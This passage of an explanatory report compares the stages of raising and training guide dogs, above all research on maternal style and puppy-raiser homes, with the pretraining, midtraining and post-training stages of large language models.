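# Maternal care and early rearing in guide dogs, and whether AI training has a comparable stage

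## The stages of making a guide dog and of training a language model

Guide dogs lead blind and visually impaired people around obstacles, along pavements and across streets. Many guide dog schools breed their own dogs, place each puppy with a volunteer household for about a year, and then train it for some months before pairing it with a handler. The Seeing Eye, in New Jersey, was the first such school in the United States and has trained guide dogs since 1929. Guide Dogs, in the United Kingdom, is the largest in the world and breeds about 1,400 puppies a year, according to *An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome* (Harvey, Craigon and colleagues, 2017).

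A school can influence its dogs when it chooses the parents, while the puppies grow up, and in formal training. Researchers disagree about how much a puppy's upbringing contributes, partly because its mother supplies half of its genes as well as its early care. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now often add a middle stage called midtraining between the bulk of a model's training and its final preparation as an assistant. Judging whether midtraining resembles early rearing in more than its position requires a clear picture of both sequences.

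### From the choice of parents to the harness

*Characterizing Early Maternal Style in a Population of Guide Dogs* (Bray, Sammel and colleagues, 2017) describes mothers at The Seeing Eye that had each lived with volunteers for about a year and a half and then done two months of guide training. Staff chose them for breeding based on health, behaviour and genetic diversity. A breeding mother has therefore already been through much of the course that her puppies will face. Schools with good pedigree records can also calculate an estimated breeding value, which measures a dog's genetic merit on one trait. *Enhancing the Selection and Performance of Working Dogs* (Bray, Otto and colleagues, 2021) recommends using these values to choose among candidates. According to The Seeing Eye's *Our Mission* (2026), about 70 adult breeding dogs live at the school's breeding station, and about 500 puppies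 are born each year.

About a week before the birth the mother moves into a pen of her own, where a hard plastic paddling pool lined with towels serves as the nest. The puppies stay in the pool for three weeks. Mothers behave quite differently in it, and the term maternal style refers to a mother's stable way of treating her litter, which researchers measure from the time she spends nursing, licking, touching and staying near the puppies. Bray and colleagues also recorded posture. In vertical nursing the mother stands or sits, in lateral nursing she lies on her side with her nipples exposed, and in ventral nursing she lies on her stomach, so that the puppies have trouble reaching them. (Both the amount of care and the posture turn out to predict which puppies graduate.)

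Staff and volunteers also weigh and handle the puppies daily, and from four weeks the puppies visit a playroom with stairs and replica kerbs while their mother stays behind, as The Seeing Eye's *Stage 1* (2024) describes. When a litter is very large, staff move some of the puppies to a mother with a smaller litter. As a side effect, those puppies are raised by a different mother from the one who passed on their genes.

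The Seeing Eye weans its puppies at five weeks and sends them to volunteers at seven or eight. Other programmes keep mother and litter together for longer. *Levels of maternal care in dogs affect adult offspring temperament* (Foyer, Wilsson and Jensen, 2016) is a study of the Swedish Armed Forces' German shepherd programme, where mothers stay with their puppies until the puppies are eight weeks old. The mother and each puppy then go to separate foster homes.

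The volunteer is called a puppy raiser, or a puppy walker in Britain. Raisers teach house manners and basic obedience, and they take the dog nearly everywhere, including shops, parades, trains and places of worship. The Seeing Eye's *Stage 2* (2024) asks them to train with patience and praise, and without food rewards. Each of the school's raisers belongs to a local club and can phone a staff coordinator for help at any hour.

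At 13 to 16 months the dog goes back to kennel life. During the first month, vets X-ray its hips and other joints, and staff watch how it copes with the change. Vets also neuter most dogs that month, except those being considered for breeding. According to The Seeing Eye's *Stage 3* (2024), an instructor then works with the dog for four months, first on campus, then on town streets and finally in places such as the New York subway. The hardest lesson is intelligent disobedience, which means ignoring a command that would put dog and handler in danger, such as an order to step off an empty subway platform. The instructor twice walks a route blindfolded to avoid giving the dog unconscious cues. Dogs that pass meet their handlers, train with them for another 18 to 25 days and start work at about two years old.

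Many dogs do not get that far. The Seeing Eye's *Stage 5* (2024) lists health problems, fear of thunder, squirrel-chasing, motion sickness and suspicion of strangers among the reasons for release. Released dogs become pets, often with their old raisers, or take up other work such as detection or search and rescue. Release tends to come late, after the school has put a good deal of time and money into the dog. In the British cohort that Harvey and colleagues followed, dogs entered training at 14.4 months on average, and those that failed for behaviour left at 17.0 months.

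### Success rates and their denominators

*Effects of maternal investment, temperament, and cognition on guide dog success* (Bray and colleagues, 2017) estimates that about 70% of dogs that enter guide training succeed. Other published rates range from about 30% upwards. Much of this variation comes from what each source counts. For example, *Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models* (Solomon, Shamis and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from the Israel Guide Dog Center, counts breeding dogs as successes and dogs placed in other assistance roles as failures.

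| School | Source | Dogs counted | Counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Seeing Eye | Bray and colleagues | Dogs entering training | Success as a guide | about 70% |
| The Seeing Eye | 2026 fact sheet | Dogs returning for formal training | Guide or breeding dog | about 60% |
| The Seeing Eye | 2024 booklet | All dogs born | Match with a blind person | 60% |
| Guide Dogs UK | Harvey and colleagues | All 1,401 dogs in a birth cohort | Qualified guide | 58% |
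| Guide Dogs UK | Harvey and colleagues | The 1,200 that qualified or failed for behaviour | Qualified guide | 68% |
| Israel Guide Dog Center | Solomon and colleagues | 990 dogs assessed before training | Guide or breeding dog | 32% |
| Swedish Armed Forces | Foyer and colleagues | Dogs from the breeding programme | Approved for military or police work | about 30% |

The two British rows describe the same 1,401 dogs. Of these, 816 qualified and 384 left because of their behaviour. The rest left for health reasons, joined the breeding stock, died or moved to other organizations. Excluding the rest raises the success rate by ten percentage points. Counting the 74 breeding dogs as successes would give a rate of 64% among all 1,401 dogs.

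The Seeing Eye's figures are hard to reconcile. With about 500 births and up to 230 matches a year, at most 46% of puppies born can be matched with a blind handler if both numbers hold steady, which is well below 60%. The booklets may be out of date. The school had just made its 17,000th match when it wrote one of them, and the total had reached 18,700 by 2026. At the present pace, those 1,700 additional matches would take more than seven years.

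Schools' success rates would not be comparable even if they shared a denominator. Hunt, England and colleagues (2020), in *Concurrent and Predictive Criterion Validity of a Puppy Behaviour Questionnaire*, note that schools may measure success by different methods and over different periods. One international survey, summarized in *Spotlight on Assistance Dogs*, counted a dog as a success only if it was still working a year after training. Standards also differ, and a low rate may reflect a high standard, since a school with plenty of puppies can be stricter. *Rejections in an non-purpose bred assistance dog population* gives this as a possible reason why an American organization with its own breeding programme reported 43% success, compared with 60% for a group without one. The informative comparisons for rearing are between dogs at one school in one period, because they all faced roughly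 the same test.

### Ages, genes, litters and questionnaires

Newborn puppies are blind and deaf, and they cannot urinate unless their mother licks them. *Developmental programming in dogs* (Chastant, 2026) divides roughly the first year into a neonatal period (birth to 2 weeks), a transitional period (2 to 3 weeks, when eyes and ears open), early socialization (about 3 to 12 weeks), late socialization (12 weeks to about 6 months) and adolescence (to about a year). These boundaries are approximate. Bray, Otto and colleagues put the socialization period, when puppies most readily form lasting responses to people, dogs and places, at roughly 2.5 to 14 weeks, and they call the months from 12 weeks to 6 months the juvenile period.

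On The Seeing Eye's schedule, a mother is present for the neonatal and transitional periods but for only about two weeks of early socialization. The raiser takes over when at least four weeks of the socialization period remain. Studies that film mothers during the first three weeks mostly record care that puppies receive before they can see or hear much.

A sensitive period is a stretch of development in which an experience has a larger or more lasting effect than it would at another time. Evidence that handling young puppies makes them calmer therefore establishes a sensitive period only if researchers have also handled older ones and found a smaller benefit.

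Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that comes from additive genetic differences, which are the effects of gene variants that sum and that parents pass on predictably. It is calculated as V_A / V_P, the additive genetic variance divided by the total variance. A heritability of 0.3 for fearfulness means that these differences account for 30% of the variation among the dogs in a colony, not that genes cause 30% of any one dog's fear. Heritability also depends on the environment. If a school raised every puppy in exactly the same way, the environmental part of V_P would shrink and heritability would rise without any change in the genes.

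Littermates share genes, a mother and a nest, so they resemble one another and are not independent data points. This litter effect matters a good deal in research on mothering. Bray and colleagues observed 138 puppies but only 21 mothers, and they could not tell individual puppies apart on video, so they gave every puppy in a litter the same maternal score. A standard correction divides the number of animals by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the litter size and r is the correlation between littermates. With litters of 6.6 and an illustrative r of 0.3, 138 puppies provide about as much information as 51 unrelated ones. Bray and colleagues adjusted their statistics for this clustering. Foyer and colleagues used a blunter method, averaging each litter and treating it as a single case.

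Many of the outcomes in this literature come from the Canine Behavioral Assessment and Research Questionnaire (C-BARQ). A dog's carer rates how often or how severely it shows particular behaviours, on a scale from 0 to 4. For guide dogs, the raiser usually does this when the dog is 6 and 12 months old. Averages over groups of questions give scores on 14 traits, including fear of strangers, aggression towards dogs, excitability and trainability. Raisers know their dogs well, but they aren't trained as raters, and different households may rate the same behaviour differently. The questionnaire was also designed for pets, and it has no scale for distractibility, the trait that best predicted outcome when Hunt and colleagues tried the C-BARQ and a British guide-dog questionnaire on the same dogs.

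### Pretraining, midtraining and post-training

A large language model generates text one fragment, or token, at a time, using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these parameters in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next token across an enormous and varied body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch to make the correct token more probable. The last stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant, chiefly through fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

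Midtraining has no standard definition. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) use a working definition of it as a phase between pretraining and post-training that typically mixes specialized data (code, mathematics, text laid out as instructions) with general text. It is usually shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. One of their mixtures was 20% code and 80% ordinary web text. Training with no general text is called continued pretraining. They also regard midtraining as a coarse form of curriculum, meaning a deliberate order of training data, because it orders whole bodies of text but not the individual examples within them. The specialized data can also be non-technical, as in alignment midtraining, which uses documents that describe the values, rules or character a model is meant to have.

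### When a middle stage counts as a layer of its own

A stage's position in the sequence is little evidence that it is a formative layer. Most Seeing Eye dogs spend a week or ten days recovering from neutering between leaving the raiser's home and starting harness training, and nobody would call that recovery formative. A middle stage counts as a formative layer if it passes tests of effect, persistence and timing.

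*Effect* requires that the stage change the result when what comes before and after is held equal. A laboratory can come close to this with language models by giving otherwise identical models different middle stages and then the same post-training. Liu and colleagues did roughly this, and they continued training their control models on ordinary web text for the same number of tokens so that all the models had equal amounts of training. A breeder cannot copy a puppy, so the nearest equivalents are to swap newborns between mothers or to split a litter between different kinds of home. Neither Bray and colleagues nor Foyer and colleagues did so. They adjusted statistically for factors such as litter size and season of birth, but this cannot remove a genetic link between a mother's behaviour and her puppies'.

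*Persistence* requires that the change survive later training. If well-mothered puppies are calmer at eight weeks but no different from other dogs at two years, the stage does not meet this criterion. Graduation is a demanding measure because it comes after a year with a raiser and months of instruction. The Swedish temperament test is less demanding because dogs take it at 15 to 18 months, before the army trains them, so it can show only that an effect outlasted the foster home. For a language model, the equivalent is to measure the change after post-training.

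The *timing* condition is met only if the same experience would have less effect at another time. Otherwise, only the amount of experience matters. If a model gains as much from the same documents when they are scattered through pretraining or added at the very end, then putting them in the middle is just a matter of convenience. In puppies, a period when experience has more effect is called a sensitive period. It is hard to test for, because a dog that first meets traffic at six months instead of ten weeks has also lived the months between without it. A developer can test timing more easily by moving a fixed set of documents earlier or later while keeping the total amount of training the same.

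## The case that a mother's behaviour shapes her puppies' success

Emily Bray, James Serpell, Robert Seyfarth and their colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania argue that a mother's behaviour in her puppies' first three weeks influences whether they qualify as guide dogs at The Seeing Eye. The puppies leave their mother at five weeks, long before the school makes that decision. Pernilla Foyer, Erik Wilsson and Per Jensen argue something similar about the adult temperament of Swedish army dogs. Both groups filmed mothers with newborn litters and then waited for the puppies to grow up. Both also rely on experiments in which researchers swapped rat pups between mothers to separate the effects of a mother's behaviour from those of her genes.

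### Measuring mothers at The Seeing Eye

The approach came from research on wild animals. Bray's supervisors, Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney, had spent 30 years studying vervet monkeys and baboons, and Bray first became interested in maternal care while watching spotted hyenas nurse, as she recalls in Functional Breeding's *Emily Bray, PhD*. Researchers who study monkeys rate mothers on two separate scales, how often they reject their infants and how closely they protect them, but a single scale was enough to describe dogs.

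Between February and August 2014, 23 mothers gave birth at the school's breeding station. Bray and colleagues left out one that had a single puppy and one that spent long periods away from her litter. The remaining 21 were nine German shepherds, eight Labradors and four golden retrievers, with 138 puppies in litters of two to ten. On three days a week for three weeks, the researchers filmed each mother for ten minutes at a time, twice in the morning and twice in the afternoon. They filmed only when the mother and all her puppies were in the pen, nobody else was there and the mother was not eating. The 6,890 minutes of video amount to about five and a half hours per litter, or roughly 1% of the puppies' first three weeks, with no footage from the night.

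Observers timed seven behaviours: being in the nesting pool, touching the puppies while lying down, licking or sniffing them, nursing in each of the three postures, and looking out of the pen while in the pool. Four people coded the films, and their timings agreed almost perfectly on a shared sample. The team then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of measurements that accounts for the most variation. A single component accounted for 54% of the variation in the seven behaviours. Physical contact correlated with it most strongly (0.90), followed by lateral nursing (0.84), and vertical nursing correlated least (0.54). All seven behaviours correlated positively with the component, even looking out of the pen, so a high score means that a mother spent a lot of time with her puppies, whatever she was doing.

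Mothers' relative positions on this scale were stable. Their scores correlated at 0.82 between the first and second weeks and at 0.89 between the second and third, although all of them did less for their puppies over time. The separate behaviours were much less steady, and only eight of the fourteen week-to-week rank correlations reached statistical significance. Vertical nursing was among the steadier ones, with rank correlations of 0.46 and 0.62. The correlations for ventral nursing were 0.30 and 0.03, so a mother's rank in the second week barely predicted her rank in the third, which weakens any claim that ventral nursing is a "style".

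Litter size also complicates the score. The researchers timed how long a mother touched or nursed at least one puppy, then divided by the number of puppies. Ten minutes of contact therefore counts as five minutes per puppy in a litter of two, but only one in a litter of ten. Mothers of small litters did score higher, as did mothers with fewer previous litters, and Labradors compared with German shepherds. Bray and colleagues adjusted for all three factors in later analyses. They also argue that the score contains information beyond these factors, because it improved predictions of how much contact a mother had with her puppies. But this improvement was to be expected, because contact is the largest component of the score.

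Two further checks used evidence from outside the films. Once a week, a familiar woman entered the pen while the mother was nursing and stayed for three minutes, first standing, then sitting, then hiding her face and ignoring the dog. In the second week, mothers with high scores spent more of that time with their puppies and less with the visitor. There was no such relationship in the first or third week. That may be partly because only four of the 17 mothers tested in the first week left the pool.

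For the other check, the researchers measured cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, in saliva from 19 mothers. They sampled each mother before and after removing half her litter for five minutes, much as staff do when they weigh puppies. Each extra point on the maternal score went with about 17% more cortisol before the separation. If there were no real link, chance would produce an association this strong about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Attentive mothers also tended to react more strongly to the separation in the first week, again at the 6% level, but not in the second. These results are only suggestive, though KPBS (2017) reported it as established that more active mothers have higher cortisol.

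### Which puppies graduated

In *Effects of maternal investment, temperament, and cognition on guide dog success*, Bray's team followed 98 puppies from birth to adulthood and found that those with highly attentive mothers were more likely to fail training. Puppies were more likely to succeed if their mother's nursing position made them work harder for milk. In Penn Current's *Helicopter mothers may hinder guide dogs’ success*, Serpell described the mothers of successful dogs as "more casual and not so inclined to coddle their pups".

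The young dogs also took temperament and problem-solving tests at 14 to 17 months, around the time they returned to the school from their raisers. In one test, dogs that were slow to solve a multistep puzzle and kept repeating actions that did not work were more likely to fail as guides. In another, dogs that later failed tended to vocalize sooner at an unfamiliar object, which the researchers took as a sign of anxiety. According to *Influence of Maternal Care on Behavioural Development of Domestic Dogs*, a later study of pet dogs that reviews Bray's results, the young dogs that had received more mothering were also more restless when left alone in an empty room and quicker to vocalize at the object.

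That suggests a simple chain in which an attentive mother raises an anxious adolescent, and the school then releases the anxious adolescent. But the chain cannot be the whole story. Bray's doctoral dissertation, *A Longitudinal Study Of Maternal Style, Young Adult Temperament And Cognition* (2018), reports that maternal style and the adolescent tests each predicted the outcome even after she controlled for the other. If mothers affected success only by making puppies anxious or poor at solving problems, then dogs with equal test scores would have had equal prospects, whatever their mothers were like. Either mothers also influenced something that the tests missed, or the tests measured anxiety and problem-solving too roughly to absorb the whole effect. (Genes shared by mother and puppy could produce the same pattern.)

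The difference still showed at graduation, which is impressive. Bray's team also measured success by the school's own decision rather than by a questionnaire.

The study is weaker on sample size. Littermates share a maternal score, so it effectively compares about twenty mothers. At the school's success rate of about 70%, around 30 of the 98 dogs would have failed, and a handful of litters with several failures each could account for much of the association. Adjusting statistically for litters gives a more accurate margin of error, but the sample of mothers is still small. The study also does not show that the first three weeks are especially important. Mothers stayed with their puppies for another two weeks, and their styles were so stable that those that hovered early probably hovered later too.

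### Which nursing posture is the easy one

The claim about posture depends on knowing which nursing positions make puppies work harder to feed. Published descriptions disagree about ventral nursing (on the stomach). Bray and colleagues originally grouped it with vertical nursing as a position that made feeding more laborious, and said that lateral nursing gave the easiest access.

Later descriptions of the graduation study link ventral nursing to the opposite outcome. In *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs*, Li (2024) describes sitting or standing as the position that takes more effort, and lying on the stomach as the one that takes less and is associated with failure. *Influence of Maternal Care on Behavioural Development of Domestic Dogs* draws the same contrast between vertical and ventral nursing. A trade-press account, dvm360's *Helicopter Parenting and Guide Dog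 Training Success* (2017), describes ventral nursing as lying on the side, the position Bray and colleagues called lateral.

Most of this could be reconciled if puppies find it hardest to feed from a standing mother, easier when she lies on her stomach and easiest when she lies on her side. Ventral nursing would then be hard compared with lateral nursing and easy compared with vertical. But if effort is what helps puppies, lateral nursing should go with failure at least as strongly as ventral nursing does, because it takes the least effort. Neither Li nor the pet-dog study mentions such a result. Alternatively, dvm360 may have the right position, and the label may have changed meaning between the two papers. That would fit the effort explanation better, but it contradicts Li, who names the stomach explicitly.

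The result for vertical nursing is better supported. Everyone agrees that a puppy has to work harder to feed from a standing or sitting mother, and mothers differed fairly consistently in how often they nursed that way. A school acting on this research would do better to track how often a mother stands to nurse than how she lies down.

### The Swedish army dogs

Foyer and colleagues studied 22 German shepherd mothers and 94 puppies, from litters born between 2011 and 2013. They filmed each litter continuously for the first three weeks and scored every second hour, day and night, on the first day after birth and on roughly the 7th, 14th and 21st days. This gave 48 hours of scored video per litter, nearly nine times as much as at The Seeing Eye. They measured how long the mother spent in the nest box, lying in contact with her puppies, nursing them and licking them, and counted how often she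 sniffed or nudged a puppy.

Again one component captured most of the variation, this time 80%, and the mothers' scores on different days correlated at between 0.84 and 0.97. When the researchers split the mothers into two halves by score, the high-scoring half nursed about twice as much per puppy and spent two and a half times as long lying in contact. The two halves hardly differed on the first day, because nearly every mother stayed with her newborns. Two teams in different countries, with different cameras and schedules, therefore found that mother dogs differ consistently in how much care they give, and this is the best-supported part of the case.

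The army tested the offspring at 15 to 18 months. The test consists of 12 situations, some friendly and some alarming, such as loud noises and dummies that appear without warning. An experienced test leader rated each dog on 25 behaviours from 1 to 5. Foyer and colleagues reduced the results for 76 dogs to four main traits. Confidence mostly reflects how a dog reacts to and recovers from being startled by something it sees. Physical engagement covers its behaviour with an object, on a table and on a metal staircase. Social engagement covers friendliness and tolerance of handling. The last trait is aggression, mainly towards the startling figures.

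More maternal care was associated with more physical engagement, social engagement and aggression. The association with aggression was the strongest, with a Wald statistic of 21.8, compared with 11.5 for physical engagement and 10.7 for social engagement. This statistic grows as an estimate moves away from zero relative to its uncertainty, and values above about 3.8 are significant here. The value for confidence was 1.4, which is not significant. Foyer and colleagues had predicted that puppies that received more care would grow into more confident, less reactive and more exploratory dogs. Their central prediction about confidence therefore failed, and the increase in aggression fits poorly with their prediction of lower reactivity.

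Foyer and colleagues interpret a high social engagement score as more engagement, but the four behaviours that define this trait all have negative weights (affability, for instance, has −0.86). This would ordinarily mean that a dog with a high score is less sociable. Researchers often flip the sign of such a scale to make it easier to read, but Foyer and colleagues do not mention doing so. If they did not flip it, the finding is the reverse of what they report.

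Litter size is a more serious worry. The Swedish team also divided most of its measurements by the number of puppies, and mothers of five or fewer puppies scored well above mothers of larger litters. The team then dropped any factor that was not statistically significant from each model, so its final models for aggression and physical engagement do not adjust for litter size. With only 22 litters, a real influence of litter size could easily fail to reach significance and still distort the estimate for maternal care. Season raises a similar problem. Only three litters were born from July to September, and they had the highest average scores on all three traits that also varied with maternal care.

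The differences were still present after the dogs had lived in foster homes, but the Swedish study did not test whether maternal care affects a dog's chance of joining the army or the police. Its results also can't be used as a proxy for graduation from a guide dog school, because some aggression may be useful in an army dog, while a guide dog has to stay calm around strangers and other dogs.

### How early mothering could last

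Neither dog study explains how three weeks of care could influence a dog nearly two years later. Both groups look for an explanation in research on laboratory rats, in which Michael Meaney and his co-workers traced how a mother's behaviour affects her offspring's response to stress in adulthood.

Some rat mothers lick and groom their pups much more than others do. These mothers also do more arched-back nursing, in which the mother crouches high over the litter. The pups have room to move and switch nipples often, and one hypothesis is that this gives them extra touch. Pups that receive a lot of this care grow up with more stress-hormone receptors in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and in shutting off the stress response. The receptors detect the hormone in the blood and help the brain stop signalling for more, so a fright causes a smaller or shorter surge in pups with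 more of them. The hippocampus of these pups also forms more of the connections that spatial learning depends on, and Bray and colleagues cite evidence of a difference in one type of receptor by the eighth day of life.

Foyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which adult rats raised by mothers that did little licking also startled more, explored an open space less and took longer to start eating in an unfamiliar place. These differences could still be inherited, since a nervous mother might lick less and also pass on genes for nervousness. So researchers cross-fostered pups, giving newborns to mothers that had not borne them. In some of these experiments, the pups' later fearfulness followed the mother that raised them rather than the one that gave birth to them, and so did the daughters' mothering when they had litters of their own. A way of treating pups can therefore pass from one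 generation to the next without genetic inheritance, so family resemblance alone does not show that a trait is genetic.

Researchers have shown that mother dogs differ consistently in their care and that these differences are associated with their puppies' later temperament and success, but they have not shown the steps in between. Neither group examined hormone receptors in the puppies' brains. Bray's dissertation used salivary cortisol to help validate the adolescent tests, but it did not trace a dog's stress response back to its mother's care. Nobody swapped litters between mothers either. Licking, which is central to the rat research, is also the least reliable of the Swedish measurements. Observers agreed on it only 65% of the time in the worst comparison, and the difference in licking between the high-care and low-care mothers could have been due to chance.

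There is a more basic difficulty as well. Rats that receive *more* care turn out calmer and better at solving problems, while guide dogs that receive more care are the ones that tend to be anxious and fail. The rat experiments support the claim that mothers matter. Taken at face value, they contradict the claim that less mothering is better. (Some studies of dogs side with the rats on this.)

In an interview with KPBS, Bray suggested that puppies benefit from small challenges, such as coping with their mother's absence, and that a mother who is always there may prevent them from experiencing things on their own. A puppy that has to stretch for a nipple, or wait for its mother to come back, becomes mildly uncomfortable and then recovers. Repeated many times, this might teach it to regulate its own arousal, which would help it cope later with places like a subway station. The challenges have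 to be manageable, so there must be a point beyond which less care does harm. The hypothesis therefore predicts that a moderate level of care works best. About twenty mothers, none of them neglectful, are too few to show where less care starts to do harm.

Rat experiments may support this idea less than they first appear to. In early studies, pups that experimenters had separated from their mothers grew into adults that were less reactive, explored more and had lower levels of stress hormone. But Foyer and colleagues explain that later work attributed the benefits of handling mainly to the extra care mothers gave their pups afterwards. If that is right, the pups gained mainly from being licked more, rather than from the challenge itself.

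The posture finding is ambiguous for the same reason. Arched-back nursing is the only rat posture that researchers have consistently linked with good outcomes, and the nearest equivalent in dogs is probably vertical nursing, which was associated with success. Researchers usually explain the rat finding by the extra touch pups get when they move around under the mother, whereas Bray explains the dog finding by the effort puppies have to make. Dogs might be a good species for separating these explanations, because licking and vertical nursing correlated at only 0.34 among the Seeing Eye mothers. In rats, licking and arched-back nursing occur together so often that researchers struggle to study one without the other. If touch is what matters, puppies that are licked a lot should do well however their mothers nurse, but if effort is what matters, puppies with standing mothers should do well however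 little they are licked.

KPBS mentions another possibility, that the mother's own stress affects her puppies. Attentive mothers may simply be anxious mothers, which the cortisol results tentatively support. Dvm360 cites a comparable finding that the sons of low-ranking baboon mothers had higher levels of stress hormones than the sons of high-ranking ones. If small challenges are what help puppies, a school could provide them by taking an attentive mother out for longer walks. But if her stress is the problem, removing her might make matters worse, since the mothers with high scores also tended to react most strongly when half their puppies were removed for five minutes.

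There have been few direct tests in dogs. *The Affect of Vertical Nursing on Cognitive Test Scores in 8-Week-Old Puppies* (From, 2020), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Arizona, examined ten litters from Canine Companions, an American assistance dog organization. Vertical nursing was measured in four randomly chosen puppies per litter, over one full day in each of the first three weeks. The amount of vertical nursing was unrelated to the puppies' performance on most of the cognitive tasks at eight weeks. Puppies with more vertical nursing did show less interest in the human experimenter, which From interprets as possible independence. That would fit the small-challenges idea, though indifference to people can be a drawback as well as an advantage in an assistance dog. The thesis also counted nursing on the back as vertical, whereas Bray and colleagues had counted it as lateral.

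Those ten litters belong to a larger project, which Canine Companions' *Science and Research* describes as a five-year study of 59 mothers that began in 2017. With nearly three times as many mothers as The Seeing Eye study, it could do much to settle whether the original findings hold up. Bray received $105,949 for it, according to the AKC Canine Health Foundation's *The Effects of Early Life Experience on Working Dog Temperament and Cognition*, and the grant ended in October 2021. The foundation lists five papers from the project, on subjects such as puppy cognition and the prediction of training outcomes. None has a title about maternal style, and neither does any paper from 2021 to 2025 on the publication list of the University of Arizona laboratory where Bray did the work.

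## The case that the raiser's home and early socialization matter

On one view, the year in a volunteer's home matters at least as much to a guide dog puppy as the weeks in the nest. The older evidence comes from puppies raised with little or no human company, in far harsher conditions than a modern school's. More recent studies compare dogs from ordinary volunteer homes, where the differences are smaller and harder to interpret.

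### Puppies that grow up without people

The idea of a socialization period came out of research on heredity. In 1945, a laboratory at Bar Harbor, Maine, began a long programme on inheritance and social behaviour in dogs (Serpell, Duffy and Jagoe, 2016, *Becoming a dog*). Its director, J. Paul Scott, wanted to know at what ages heredity was most likely to show its effects. In the process, his team noticed that the environment was particularly likely to affect behaviour at certain ages (Scott, 1958, *Critical Periods in the Development of Social Behavior in Puppies*). In *Genetics and the Social Behaviour of the Dog*, Scott and Fuller (1965) put the socialization period at 3 to 14 weeks and argued that puppies need regular human contact in those weeks if they are not to fear people as adults. They also concluded, from tests of five breeds, that heredity affects almost every trait they measured.

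In *Critical period in the social development of dogs*, Freedman, King and Elliot (1961) kept litters with their mothers in fenced one-acre fields, away from people, from 2 to 14 weeks of age. They brought different puppies indoors at different ages, played with them for a week and put them back. After five weeks of age, the puppies increasingly shrank from people. Those that had not had their week of play by 14 weeks withdrew so intensely that they could no longer form normal relationships with people.

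This experiment comes close to a proper test of timing because the puppies all received the same week of play at different ages, although the older ones had also gone longer without people. But it concerns almost total isolation. Because puppies at The Seeing Eye are handled daily, even one with a poor raiser has had far more human contact than the puppies in the fields. The result shows that a puppy needs some human company before about 14 weeks, but not that one reasonably good home produces a better guide dog than another.

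### Guide dog puppies that stayed in the kennel

Clarence Pfaffenberger, the volunteer director of research at Guide Dogs for the Blind in San Rafael, California, applied Scott's ideas at a working school. In 1959 he and Scott published evidence that puppies that stayed too long in the school's kennels did worse as guide dogs. Science News reported the finding that December in *Dogs Too Long in Kennels Fail the Blind* (1959). Six months later Pfaffenberger told Sports Illustrated, in *A New Lead to Superdogs* (1960), that even a well-bred puppy with high test scores could become useless for training if it was not living with a family by 12 or 13 weeks.

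San Rafael puppies met very few people before they left the kennel. Until the seventh week they saw only the kennel workers who cleaned the runs and brought food. From eight weeks, each puppy had half an hour of informal training a week, when it also met new people, noises and animals. At the end of the 12th week, eight experts scored it on a mock city block, where someone pushed a handcart straight at it. A family home was the first place where these puppies had people around all day. A few more weeks in the kennel could plausibly do them real harm, but the same delay might do less harm at a school that handles its puppies daily.

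Sports Illustrated also reported that the school's success rate had risen from between 20% and 25% to 90%. Early homes cannot explain all of that rise, because the school had also begun to reject puppies that scored badly and was breeding closely from a few high-scoring dogs, above all a German shepherd called Frankie of Ledge Acres. The two figures also describe different groups. Pfaffenberger's low early rate was for adult dogs from ordinary homes and breeders, whereas the 90% was for puppies bred at the school and may leave out those that failed the test at 12 weeks.

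The kennel comparison avoids this problem because all the dogs belonged to one school, but nobody chose at random which puppies would leave late. If staff or families picked the boldest puppies first, the shyest would have waited longest, and they might have failed wherever they lived. Illness could also have kept a puppy in the kennel longer and made it less fit for work later.

Pfaffenberger would reply that even puppies with high scores deteriorated. That is a good answer only if the scores captured most of what makes a guide dog, and there is some reason to doubt that they did. The same school later tried a different test, a British one with eight parts, on 249 of its puppies. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Does a Standardized Test of Puppy Behavior Predict Guide Dog Success?* reports that the results did not reliably predict success. Although this was not Pfaffenberger's test, the finding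 suggests that two puppies with equal scores may still have quite different prospects.

Goddard and Beilharz (1982), in *Genetic and Environmental Factors Affecting the Suitability of Dogs as Guide Dogs*, analysed Australian records of 1,031 dogs born between 1963 and 1975 and placed with volunteers at 6 to 12 weeks old. Neither age at placement nor the number of homes a puppy passed through had a detectable effect on success. Goddard and Beilharz point out that this does not contradict the Californian result, because nearly all their puppies had moved before 13 weeks, when performance began to decline with later placement at San Rafael. Together, the two studies suggest that a puppy should be in a home by about 12 weeks, but that moving at seven weeks instead of ten makes little difference.

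The same records also suggest that a volunteer's home isn't enough by itself. The Australian school started its puppy-raising scheme because only about 20% of the adult dogs donated by the public were suitable. Donated puppies raised in the scheme did no better. Their adjusted success rate was 19%, compared with 38% for puppies the school had bred. The comparison with donated adults is rough, because people may have donated only adult dogs that already seemed promising. Still, if a supervised home made a large difference, the donated puppies should have outperformed the donated adults.

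Success also varied widely from year to year in both groups at once. In 1968, 50% of the school's own puppies and 29% of the donated ones succeeded, but in 1972 only 19% and 9% did. Goddard and Beilharz presume that the causes were environmental and suggest the puppy-raising scheme, the supply of dogs and changes in training staff. Of these, only the puppy-raising scheme would be evidence that the raiser's home matters.

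Newer evidence on early socialization is thin. A set of conference slides, IWDBA's *Critical periods of socialization and impact on temperament of the dog* (2023), compares groups of guide dog puppies with different early socialization. The groups differed in how many low behaviour scores they received (p = 0.04). Depending on the group, a school would need an estimated 492 to 1,073 puppies to produce 140 guide dogs. These numbers are projections that assume every dog with a moderate or severe problem on its final behaviour checklist is unsuitable, not counts of dogs that graduated or failed.

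### Frights, pets and experienced raisers at The Seeing Eye

The largest study of raisers' homes also comes from The Seeing Eye. *Aspects of Juvenile and Adolescent Environment Predict Aggression and Fear* (Serpell and Duffy, 2016) analysed 978 of the school's dogs, about ten times as many as the study that linked attentive mothers with failure, which Serpell also worked on. All the puppies had spent their first seven or eight weeks in much the same surroundings before they went to different households. This makes it easier to separate the effects of the home from those of the first weeks, but not from those of inheritance.

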